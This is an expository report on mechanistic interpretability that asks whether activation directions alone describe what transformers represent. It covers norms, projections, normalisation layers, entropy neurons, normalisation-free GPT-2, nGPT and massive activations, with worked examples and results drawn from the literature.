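# Activation magnitude and feature directions: testing whether directions alone describe what a neural network represents

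## Norm, direction and what direction-only accounts claim

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, and each layer computes new lists from earlier ones. The list at one layer for one input position is an *activation vector*. In a language model, a position is one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these vectors represent. Much of their work assumes that a *feature*, meaning a property of the input or an intermediate result that the network uses, corresponds to a direction in *activation space*, the space of all possible activation vectors at a layer.

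A vector has a length as well as a direction, and length seems to matter in some findings. Certain recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, distinguish the items by magnitude. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain a few activation values far larger than the rest. Such findings may or may not contradict the claim that directions alone describe what a network represents, depending on what "direction" and "magnitude" mean in each case. Researchers use both words in several ways.

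### Length, direction and projection

The activation vector (3, 4) has a *norm*, or Euclidean length, of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing each entry by the norm gives the vector's *direction*, (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. Vectors in real networks often have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

Two more quantities compare a vector with a chosen vector of length one. The *projection* is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The projection of (3, 4) on (1, 0) is 3. The *cosine similarity* is the projection divided by the first vector's norm, here 3/5 = 0.6, and it depends only on the angle between them.

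Doubling the activation vector to (6, 8) raises its norm to 10 and its projection on (1, 0) to 6, but its direction is still (0.6, 0.8) and its cosine with (1, 0) is still 0.6. In general, doubling an activation vector doubles its projection on every unit vector and changes none of its cosines. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort the common measurements of interpretability research by which transformations of the space leave them unchanged. Rotation and uniform rescaling both preserve cosines and angles. Rotation also preserves norms, distances and the size of an intervention, but rescaling changes them. A linear map that stretches some axes more than others changes all of these measurements and preserves only facts such as which vectors lie in a common plane.

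When researchers measure a feature by projection, the projection is therefore the feature's size. So "the feature is a direction" can mean two things. On a strict reading, a list of the directions present in an activation vector fully describes that vector. On a graded reading, the list must also include each direction's *strength*, or *coefficient*. People who defend or attack a "direction-only" account do not always say which reading they mean.

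The ambiguity appears within single experiments. Yao and colleagues point to a study by Arditi and colleagues of how language models refuse requests. Arditi and colleagues computed one vector, the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, and used it in two ways. They added the vector to activations at its full length, so its length affected the result. They also scaled it to length one and removed that direction from the activations, so its original length had no effect. Both interventions worked, and they reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues do not dispute either result, but they object that the two uses concern different mathematical objects, a displacement and a direction, so the combined conclusion is stronger than what either use establishes.

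### The tools, and the parts of the network they act on

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a feature from activation vectors while the network stays fixed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries, sometimes with a constant added. If it predicts well, a weighted sum can extract the information, but the network may not use it. The probe's weights also need not point along the direction in which the network stores the feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) illustrate this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose a network adds (1, 0) for each unit of "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for each unit of "happy". Then (3, 4) contains five units of "happy" and no "cat", but its projection on the "cat" direction is 3 because the two directions overlap. A probe with weights (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the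 "happy" direction, correctly gives 0. So "strength along a direction" can mean either the projection or the coefficient in a sum, and the two agree only when the directions are perpendicular.

An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an activation vector, made to see how the output changes. It is the main way to find out whether the network uses the information a probe can extract. Steering adds a multiple of some vector; ablation subtracts the projection along a direction. Starting from (3, 4), ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 4), and adding 2 × (1, 0) gives (5, 4). Both operations change the activation vector's direction as well as its norm (from 5 to 4 and to about 6.4, respectively), so neither can show by itself which change affected the output. The same steering coefficient can also stand for displacements of different size in different methods. Yao and colleagues note that of two well-known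 methods, Contrastive Activation Addition and Activation Addition, one normalises its vectors across behaviours and the other leaves them at whatever length the sampled activations gave. Probe weights and steering vectors are not interchangeable either, although both are lists of the same length. If one doubles the first coordinate of every activation vector, the first entry of a steering vector must be doubled to keep its effect, whereas the first weight of a probe must be halved to keep its output.

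A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate model that researchers train to rebuild activation vectors from a large dictionary of learned directions, only a few of them active at a time. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into strengths f₁, f₂, … by a linear map followed by a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by the matching direction and adds the results, plus a constant vector:

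ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

In the classic design, training minimises the squared length of the error h − ĥ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero and makes the rest too small, an effect known as shrinkage. The directions need a fixed length, usually one, for the strengths to be meaningful. Otherwise, doubling d₁ and halving f₁ would rebuild the same vector at a lower penalty. Garg and colleagues point out that the design of an SAE assumes both that features add up linearly and that a linear encoder can recover them. An SAE thus applies the graded account, and a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the account is true.

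The *residual stream* of a transformer is a running vector, one for each token position, to which every layer adds its output. If h is the vector before a layer and F(h) is the layer's output, the vector afterwards is h + F(h). If features are directions, a layer can add a feature by adding a vector in that feature's direction, and the feature stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The stream's norm can also change from layer to layer, and typically grows with depth.

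A *normalisation layer* rescales a vector to a standard size before the next computation. Two kinds are common. For a vector h with d entries, mean μ and variance σ², the formulas for entry i are:

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · (hᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + bᵢ

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε)

Here gᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without ε and the learned numbers, both formulas return a vector of norm √d whatever the norm of the input, unless the input is all zeros or, for LayerNorm, has all entries equal. RMSNorm maps both (3, 4) and (6, 8) to about (0.85, 1.13), so a later computation that receives only this output cannot depend on the doubling. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, which also removes some of the direction, so it maps (3, 4), (6, 8) and (10, 11) to (−1, 1). The subtraction removes one dimension, which is a large loss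 for a vector with two entries but a small one for a vector with thousands.

Normalisation removes the vector's overall scale, but the next computation still receives each feature's strength relative to the rest of the vector. Doubling the whole of (3, 4) has no effect after normalisation, but doubling only the first feature gives (6, 4), which has a different direction. A network can therefore use graded strengths even at a point where it cannot use the norm, and experiments that treat the two as one quantity will give confusing results.

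### The linear representation hypothesis

The *linear representation hypothesis* is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions. It has a long background in work on word embeddings, the vectors that early language models assigned to words, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The present usage comes largely from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who call a representation linear if features correspond to directions in activation space. In their formulation each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and an activation vector in which several features are active with values x₁, x₂, … is the sum

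x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The definition includes the values x, so the founding statement allows features to vary in degree. Elhage and colleagues argue that linear codes suit networks because most of what a network computes is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step. They concede that one can build non-linear codes and decode them over several layers, but they expect such codes to be inefficient. They also propose *superposition*, in which a network can store more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat.

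The hypothesis contains two claims, that a network stores features as a weighted sum and that a weighted sum can recover them. A network could satisfy the first without the second, because linear recovery requires more neurons than non-linear recovery. Results from 2006 in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, imply that if at most k of m features are active at once, a non-linear decoder can recover them from on the order of k log(m/k) neurons. Garg and colleagues prove that the number a linear decoder needs grows roughly with k².

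Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, aim to define "linear representation". They start from pairs of words or sentences that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", and connect three ideas: the differences between such pairs share a direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates part of the intervention version as an inequality, that adding a multiple of the concept's direction to the model's representation raises the probability of the concept. If this holds from every starting point and for every positive multiple, adding more of the direction always raises the probability, but the inequality doesn't specify by how much.

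Park and colleagues also show that cosines and projections depend on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors, and they propose a non-Euclidean one that respects the structure of language. A vector's norm depends on this choice too. Under a rule that gives the second coordinate four times the weight, (3, 4) has a norm of about 8.5. Below, "the norm" means the Euclidean norm, partly because a transformer's RMSNorm divides it out.

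How much of a network the hypothesis covers is a separate matter. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, divides it into two claims:

- The weak form says that some or many of the features a network uses are directions.
- The strong form says that all of them are, or the vast majority.

Smith calls such a direction an "atom" and explains in a footnote that an activation vector decomposes into atoms "with associated activations". So the strong form also includes feature strengths, and although it covers every feature, it does not claim that strengths are irrelevant. In 2024, Smith thought that considerable evidence supported the weak form but that the strong form was speculative. Smith later wrote that "is wrong" would have been the better title.

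A single feature that a network demonstrably uses, and that no direction captures, is enough to refute the strong form, at least in its "all" version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates, including days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. No such case refutes the weak form, so Lee and colleagues doubt whether it should be called a hypothesis. Whether some of the candidates are counterexamples also depends on what counts as linear. Chris Olah's definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) requires only that features add together and scale with intensity, which a feature of two or more dimensions can do. The most relevant case against the strong form here comes from *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues,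 2024), because its alternative to direction is magnitude.

### Four things called magnitude

The weak form requires only some features to be directions, so any other information may be stored in a norm, a scale or a single coordinate. It therefore doesn't restrict any of the quantities below, whereas the strict account and the strong form do.

| Quantity | Strict account: directions alone | Strong form: directions with strengths |
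|---|---|---|
| Norm of the whole vector | Carries no information | May vary as a by-product of strengths, but cannot itself encode a feature |
| Strength along one direction | Only presence or absence counts | Permitted, and part of the definition |
| Relative scale of several items on shared directions | Forbidden | Forbidden if the items are separate features |
| Extreme value in one coordinate | The coordinate's direction may count, its size may not | Permitted, as a very large strength |

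The **norm of the whole vector** can be calculated from the full list of strengths. When the feature directions are perpendicular and of length one, the squared norm is the sum of the squared strengths. A correlation between the norm and some property of the input, such as how common a word is, is therefore consistent with the strong form. A network that used the norm itself as a variable would contradict it, because no projection equals the norm everywhere. For example, (5, 0) and (−5, 0) both have norm 5, but every projection gives them values of opposite sign or gives zero for both. In practice the difference can be hard to detect. The vector (100, 3) has a norm of 100.04 and a first coordinate of 100, and if most activation vectors look like that, a probe on the norm and a probe on one direction will give nearly the same values.

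The strict account is weakest on **strength along one direction**. Lee and colleagues cite the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers raised the feature's strength without changing its direction, the model wrote more about the bridge. The strict account can explain this as long as greater strength means more of the same concept. If a low strength stood for one concept and a high strength for an unrelated one, one direction would represent two features, and the list of directions would no longer be a list of what the network represents.

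**Relative scale** is harder for direction-only accounts to accommodate. Suppose a network must store two digits along a single direction. It could store the first at full size and the second at a tenth, so that a 2 followed by a 3 becomes 2.3. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover both digits from that one value, but a linear probe cannot recover the second, because any multiple of 2.3 mixes the two. Csordás and colleagues report that small recurrent networks store sequences in a related way, with each token at its own order of magnitude, and call the result an onion representation. By the definitions of Garg and colleagues, the two-digit code still counts as linear *storage*, since the activation vector is a weighted sum of the digits' storage vectors, which are parallel but differ in length. It fails only the requirement of linear *recovery*. The code is a counterexample to the strong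 form as Smith states it, which gives each feature a direction.

An **extreme value in one coordinate** is the weakest evidence against the hypothesis, although it looks the most dramatic. A coordinate is a projection on one axis, so an enormous coordinate is an enormous strength along that axis. The hypothesis does not explain why the value is so large or why it falls on an axis at all. Elhage and colleagues observe that applying an invertible linear map to the vectors in a word embedding, then undoing it in the weights that follow, gives an identical model with different coordinates. Where that holds, no single coordinate is special. If an extreme value still reliably falls on one, that suggests the architecture or the training procedure treats the axes differently.

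When some coordinates have extreme values, cosine similarity barely reflects features encoded in the smaller ones. For example, the vectors (3, 4000) and (−3, 4000) have opposite first coordinates, but their cosine similarity is about 0.999999.

### The order of the tests

These distinctions suggest that an investigator should first check where in the architecture the norm can affect anything, since a normalisation layer may have removed it. The next step is to look for extreme values, because one dominant coordinate distorts every norm and cosine measured afterwards. The investigator can then use probes and perturbations that change the norm and the direction separately. If the evidence comes from an SAE, the investigator also has to correct its scores for a dominant direction and check how far the sparsity penalty has lowered the feature strengths. These checks should come before asking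 what different strengths of one feature mean, whether a network stores several items at different scales, and whether directions are still enough to describe what it represents.

This report checks the tools before reaching a verdict because a faulty measurement can look like a real non-linear code. If a dictionary fails to rebuild an activation vector at its full size, the vector may contain something that directions cannot express, or the dictionary's penalty may have pulled the feature strengths down. Lee and colleagues describe how a study of the board game Othello came close to a similar mistake. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a small transformer that predicts Othello moves, to see whether its activations encode the board. Probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, which looks like evidence for a non-linear code. But probes for "my"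 and "your" pieces reached 99 per cent at the fourth layer. The network did encode the board linearly, and the researchers had first probed for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. A claim that a network represents things by magnitude needs the same four details.

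## Finding where a transformer can use the norm

In the standard transformer design, a normalisation layer comes before every *sublayer* (each attention block and each multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and another comes before the output. The sublayers receive only a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so the stream's norm can affect them only indirectly.

### What normalisation removes

RMSNorm gives (3, 4) and (6, 8) the same output because, leaving out ε, multiplying the input h by a positive number c also multiplies the denominator by c:

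RMSNorm(ch)ᵢ = gᵢ · chᵢ / (c · √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)) = RMSNorm(h)ᵢ

The factor c also cancels in LayerNorm, because scaling the input by c multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation by c. A sublayer that comes after either normalization layer therefore cannot respond directly to the norm, whatever its weights are.

The cancellation is only approximate, because ε does not grow with c. If ε is 0.00001 and the mean square of the entries is 1, ε changes the output by about five parts in a million. If the mean square is also 0.00001, the output shrinks to 0.71 of the size it would have without ε. This matters mainly for experiments that scale vectors down a long way.

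The cancellation also applies only when the whole vector grows. Suppose the stream always contains a component of length 12 along one fixed direction, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to it. If the rest has length 9, the norm is 15, and after rescaling to length one the fixed component is 0.8. If the rest grows to 16, the norm is 20 and the fixed component falls to 0.6. In principle, a network could therefore convert the norm into a strength along the fixed direction, which a later sublayer could read with an ordinary projection.

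Finally, normalisation removes the norm of the stream, but the vectors that a sublayer computes from it can still vary in norm. An attention block computes a *query* for the current position and a *key* for each position it can attend to, then scores each key by its dot product with the query. Doubling the query doubles every score, so the query's length matters.

### How the norm controls later turns

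The norm still has an effect when a sublayer adds its output to the stream, because nothing rescales the stream before the addition. The output has the same length whatever the norm of the stream, since the sublayer received only the normalised copy. Suppose it has length 5 and is perpendicular to the stream:

- If the stream has norm 20, the sum points arctan(5/20), or about 14 degrees, away from the old direction.
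- If the stream has norm 40, the same addition turns it by only arctan(5/40), or about 7 degrees.

Adding a vector parallel to the residual stream does not turn the stream, but it changes the norm and therefore how far later additions turn it. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *nGPT* that the norm can also differ a lot between tokens. Outputs of equal length can therefore turn one token's vector much further than another's.

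Doubling a vector h at one position is equivalent to halving everything that later sublayers add at that position. The next sum becomes 2h + F = 2(h + F/2), the following normalisation layer removes the factor 2, and the same argument applies at each later layer. Doubling the vector just before the final normalisation changes nothing, because no additions follow. So if rescaling a vector halfway through a network changes the output, this does not show that any sublayer detects the norm, because the later layers may only have changed the vector's direction less, or more, than usual. The same caution applies to the perturbation experiments on Pythia and TinyLlama in a later section.

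### Entropy neurons

The norm also matters at the end of the network. After the final normalisation, the model multiplies the vector by the *unembedding matrix* to get one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor leaves their ranking unchanged but makes the probabilities more even, as measured by *entropy*, so the model is less confident.

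Some neurons in the last MLP seem to work by shrinking the logits. A neuron here is one entry of the MLP's hidden vector, and it adds a multiple of a fixed vector, its output weights, to the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov noticed that a few neurons in GPT-2 had large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. This was odd, because training penalises large weights and should have shrunk any that did nothing useful. Gurnee and colleagues found the same neurons independently and named them entropy neurons. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, then worked out the mechanism:

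1. The unembedding matrix nearly ignores a few directions. In GPT-2 Small it maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, so it has ample room to preserve all of them. Yet its singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches 768 perpendicular input directions, drop almost to zero at around the 755th.
2. An entropy neuron's output weights lie almost entirely in these ignored directions. When the neuron is active, it raises the norm of the stream and barely changes the logits directly.
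3. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by a larger number, which shrinks the part that the unembedding matrix does not ignore.
4. The logits shrink together and the model becomes less confident, usually without changing its top choice.

For example, suppose the readable part of the stream has norm 4 and the ignored part is zero. If the neuron adds a perpendicular, ignored part of length 3, the norm rises from 4 to 5. The normalised readable part and every logit then shrink to 4/5 = 0.8 of their former size, leaving aside LayerNorm's learned bias, whose contribution to the logits does not shrink. In a choice between two tokens with logits 2 and 0, the logits become 1.6 and 0, and the probability of the first token falls from 0.88 to 0.83.

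Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by *mean ablation*, which fixes a neuron's activation at its average value. They measured the average absolute change in the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token), once with the final LayerNorm recomputing its denominator and once with the denominator held at its original value. On 25,600 tokens of web text, the two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, holding the denominator fixed made the change in loss much smaller, and in some cases removed most of it.

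About 80 per cent of the effect of entropy neurons depended on the denominator in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 per cent did in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training are responsible. One candidate is dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training. They compared two versions of a small Pythia model, and the one trained with dropout had a set of directions that was more clearly ignored.

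The neurons also respond to context. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which the model predicts with high confidence. During the copy, they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average in the original passage. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent, which suggests that the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. For repeated phrases in natural text, the fall was at most 20 per cent. The neuron seems to work as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right and preventing a very large loss when it is confidently wrong.

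### Whether this counts as a direction or a norm

Both sides of the dispute about direction-only accounts could cite entropy neurons. An entropy neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, so its contribution is a strength along a direction. A full list of directions and strengths would include this contribution, and a linear probe could recover it before the final normalisation, so the graded reading leaves nothing out.

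But where the mechanism is strong, the contribution has little effect except through division by the norm. In the worked example, adding −3 along the ignored direction, or 3 along a different ignored direction, would give the same norm of 5 and the same loss of confidence as adding +3. Reversing the direction of a feature in the usual sense should instead reverse its effect. The sign does matter if the stream already contains something in that direction. For example, if it contains +3, adding −3 restores the norm to 4 and raises confidence. An experiment that compares signs or directions should therefore match the final norms.

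Scale invariance also complicates the case for the norm. The vector in the example is (4, 3), where the first component is the readable part. Doubling the vector to (8, 6) doubles the norm but leaves the logits unchanged. The logits depend on the ratio of the readable part to the norm, which is determined by the vector's direction. The neuron changed this ratio by turning the vector about 37 degrees away from the readable directions.

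Entropy neurons therefore don't refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, because the list of strengths still determines the output. But they show that the effect of each strength can't be calculated separately, because all the strengths contribute to the same denominator. Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, multiplies one component's output by the unembedding matrix and holds the denominator fixed, so it misses most of what a typical entropy neuron does in GPT-2 Small.

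The shortcut also fails for larger components. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared its estimates with the exact effect of subtracting each attention head's output in GPT-2 Small. The average error was 49 per cent of the average effect (confidence interval 30 to 66 per cent).

### Removing the normalisation

If transformers depend heavily on dividing by the norm, removing the division should damage them. Baroni and colleagues removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2 (124 million to 1.5 billion parameters). At each LayerNorm, they replaced the standard deviation, which differs from position to position, with a single constant. Doing this at every LayerNorm at once broke the models irreparably, so they changed one at a time and trained the model further in between. They also penalized differences in standard deviation between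 positions during training. As a control, they trained unmodified copies for the same number of additional steps.

The table gives the average loss on two sets of text, OpenWebText and the Pile. OpenWebText is the kind of text used in the further training. The Pile is more varied, and Baroni and colleagues dropped sequences from it that contain tokens OpenWebText lacks. The "with" columns show the loss of the original model or the control, whichever is lower.

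| Model | OpenWebText, with | OpenWebText, without | Filtered Pile, with | Filtered Pile, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.399 |

The cost is between 0.01 and 0.10. Longer training did not close the gap, so normalisation seems to give a small but lasting benefit.

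GPT-2 XL without normalisation fails severely on rare inputs. On the unfiltered Pile, its average loss was 130, against 2.44 for the original model. Three samples out of 10,000 caused nearly all of this. They contained control characters or combinations of whitespace that were missing from the further training data, and the loss on some single tokens exceeded a million. A likely reason is that normalisation limits the logits by fixing the size of the final vector, and the modified model has no such limit.

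In the model without normalisation, the entropy neurons kept their large weights and their output still lay mostly in the ignored directions, but ablating them no longer had a measurable effect on entropy or loss. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three together lowered entropy by over 3 per cent and changed loss by only 0.1 per cent. This is good evidence for the mechanism of Stolfo and colleagues, because the neurons were still there and only the division had been removed. However, the control showed that further training alone had already weakened the neurons somewhat, which complicates the comparison.

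Without normalisation, GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (Baroni and colleagues print the lower calibration error as 0.0019, but give its interval as 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing the entropy neurons can't fully explain the differences between the models with and without normalisation. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three in the control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the model without normalisation, but a difference of 0.06 in the loss remained. In GPT-2 XL, the model without normalisation was only slightly overconfident, and the control was even more confident.

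These results suggest that GPT-2 needs the division mainly to regulate confidence and limit extreme outputs, and that most of its ability to predict text does not depend on it. These models had all learned with normalisation, so the results don't show that a model could learn equally well without it from the start. The sublayers of the modified models could now respond to the norm directly, but the models did not put it to new use. Their norms became more even. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm at the first position fell from about 3,600, a pattern related to massive activations, to between 300 and 500. The penalty encouraged this change, but Baroni and colleagues also saw it in runs without the penalty.

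### Holding every vector at norm one

Loshchilov and colleagues tested the opposite change: they trained transformers in which the residual stream always has norm one. Their design, nGPT, has no LayerNorm or RMSNorm. After each attention block it computes

h ← Norm(h + α(h_A − h))

where Norm rescales a vector to length one, h_A is the block's output after the same rescaling, and α is a learned step size for each coordinate. The MLPs use the same rule with their own step sizes. If α is 0.2 in every coordinate and h_A is perpendicular to h, the new vector points along 0.8h + 0.2h_A, which is again a turn of about 14 degrees. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the average α was 0.20 for attention and 0.32 for the MLPs.

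In an ordinary transformer, a block turns a token's vector less when the vector is long and more when the block's output is long. Here the learned α replaces those norms in scaling the turn, but α is the same for every input, so the size of the turn no longer depends on either length.

The final hidden state and the rows of the unembedding matrix all have length one, so every logit lies between −1 and 1 without rescaling. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, no token could then receive a probability above about 0.015 per cent. nGPT therefore multiplies the logits by learned scales, and it has further scales inside the attention blocks and MLPs. Loshchilov and colleagues write that these factors "seem to compensate for the removal of magnitude information". Accuracy was only slightly worse when the internal scales were fixed and all logits shared a single learned scale.

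nGPT can also still vary its confidence from one position to the next. A vector of norm one can have a readable part of 0.8 and an ignored part of 0.6, which shrinks the logits just as in the earlier example. This requires an unembedding matrix that nearly ignores some directions, but not a norm that varies.

Fixing the norms did not hurt performance and may have improved it. With 1 billion parameters and a context of 4,000 tokens, nGPT needed 20,000 training steps to reach the loss that the ordinary transformer reached after 200,000. Each step took 80 per cent longer, so nGPT reached that loss about five or six times faster. It needed about a quarter as many steps as the ordinary transformer with contexts of 1,000 tokens, and about a twentieth as many with 8,000.

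The gain was smaller in a later and larger test. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, trained models with up to 30 billion parameters that combine attention with Mamba-2, another kind of sequence layer. The nGPT versions had a validation loss 2.6 to 3.4 per cent lower than the ordinary ones, and the largest matched its counterpart with about half the training tokens. They also changed the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule, and they caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one change. In their smaller models, one optimiser setting alone saved 15 to 20 per cent of the tokens. Fixed norms may account for much of the remaining gain, but the experiment does not measure how much.

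A language model therefore does not need a residual stream whose norm can vary, at least up to this size. Ordinary transformers may still make use of a varying norm, and entropy neurons suggest that some do. Features can also still differ in relative strength when the norm is fixed.

One magnitude, the logit scale, remained important in nGPT. In a run with 8 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, Loshchilov and Ginsburg found that its average kept growing, roughly with the logarithm of training time. They note that the lengths of the unembedding matrix's rows play the same role in an ordinary transformer. In both designs this magnitude is part of the weights and is the same for every input, so it cannot carry information about a particular text.

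## Finding massive activations and deciding whether they carry information

Before interpreting a norm, an investigator should check whether a few coordinates produce nearly all of it. In the language model LLaMA2-13B, the first token's activation vector has 5,120 entries, and in the middle layers two of them stay near −1,278 and −788. Those two alone give the vector a norm of about 1,501. If the other 5,118 entries each had magnitude 1, which is more than most of them have, the norm would be 1,503, and doubling them all would raise it only to 1,508. A token with entries of magnitude 1 and without the two large ones would have a norm of about 72. The average norm over a ten-token sentence would then be about 215, three times the norm of each token after the first.

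The large entries also dominate cosines between such vectors, as in the earlier example of (3, 4000) and (−3, 4000). They can distort the scores of a sparse autoencoder, and a later section gives the correction.

### The criterion, and where the values occur

Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues named these values *massive activations* in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). Their criterion, which they call loose, is a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude across all positions at that layer. In LLaMA2-7B, four of the about 40,000 values that a short sentence produced at one layer met this criterion, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477 against a median of 0.2. The largest value in Mixtral-8x7B was 7,100, and some in LLaMA2-70B exceeded 15,000.

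Running each model on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens and recording the largest activations at every layer shows where massive activations occur. Within each model, their coordinates are the same for every input: 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, and 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B. Which tokens have them depends on the model. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token does. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or newline does too, and in Mixtral so do other punctuation marks and words such as "and" and "of". The values appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they emerge in layer 2, hardly change until layer 30, and then shrink.

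Massive activations differ from the *outlier features* that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022. An outlier feature is a coordinate that is fairly large at many tokens and so affects all their norms, whereas massive activations make a few tokens incomparable with the rest. Mingjie Sun and colleagues counted a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than 25 per cent of layers and at more than 6 per cent of tokens, in over 90 of the 100 sequences. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of these coordinates had massive activations, so an investigator has to look for both.

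More recent models differ greatly in the size of their largest values. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 open models from eight families on the same 5,000 texts. Their slightly different criterion compares a value with the median of its own token's vector. The table shows some of their results, each measured at one representative location in the model.

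| Model | Largest value | Median magnitude in that token | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,318 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | 2,849 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.578 | 2,616 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 573 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |

Chen and colleagues report that 20 of the 24 models meet the criterion. That count may be slightly too high, because the values they list for two of the 20, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5-27B, give ratios of only 59 and 742. Qwen2.5-1.5B has very large values but fails because the rest of the token's vector is large as well. The other three that fail are Qwen3.5 models with small activations overall.

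Larger models within a family usually have larger peaks, but family matters more than size. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and its peak is 23 times lower than that of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model of similar size. A second pair showed a 14-fold difference. These two comparisons don't establish that the mixture-of-experts design is the cause, since the training recipes may also differ. Anyone measuring norms needs to check each model separately, because a threshold that suits LLaMA2 may be far too low for Gemma 3 and too high for Qwen3.5.

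### How an MLP writes the values

Massive activations usually start in one or two early MLPs. Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them through several Llama and Qwen models, and call them spikes. For a normalised input vector h, the MLP in these models computes

MLP(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

where the W's are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For the tokens that acquire spikes in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU changes its input very little, so the MLP in effect multiplies two linear functions of h. Its output is then quadratic in h. In the coordinates where spikes appear, one direction dominates the quadratic, and the output in coordinate k is approximately

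λ_k (s · h)²

Here s is a unit vector, and λ_k is an exceptionally large constant. All the spike coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together in fixed proportions.

The squaring makes the MLP very selective. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so a normalised vector has norm 64, ignoring the normalisation layer's learned weights. The squared projection is 64² = 4,096 when h points exactly along s, but averages 1 when h points in a random direction. An aligned token therefore receives an output thousands of times larger than a typical one. A massive activation begins as an ordinary feature direction, which the MLP detects and amplifies.

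The first token aligns with s because it can attend only to itself. This reduces the attention block to a fixed linear map, which turns the token's vector towards s. Which token comes first hardly matters. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues put each vocabulary item in first position, at least 98 per cent developed spikes in each of seven models. Full stops and newlines align with s for a similar reason, since in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

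*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same abrupt start in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B. Shi, Wang and colleagues also find that the normalisation layer just before the MLP contributes. Its learned weights are large in some coordinates, and at layer 7 the first token's vector is concentrated in those coordinates, so that vector leaves the normalisation layer larger than the other tokens' vectors. The MLP then does most of the amplification. This account is compatible with that of Shangwen Sun and colleagues, who fold the normalisation weights into the matrices that follow.

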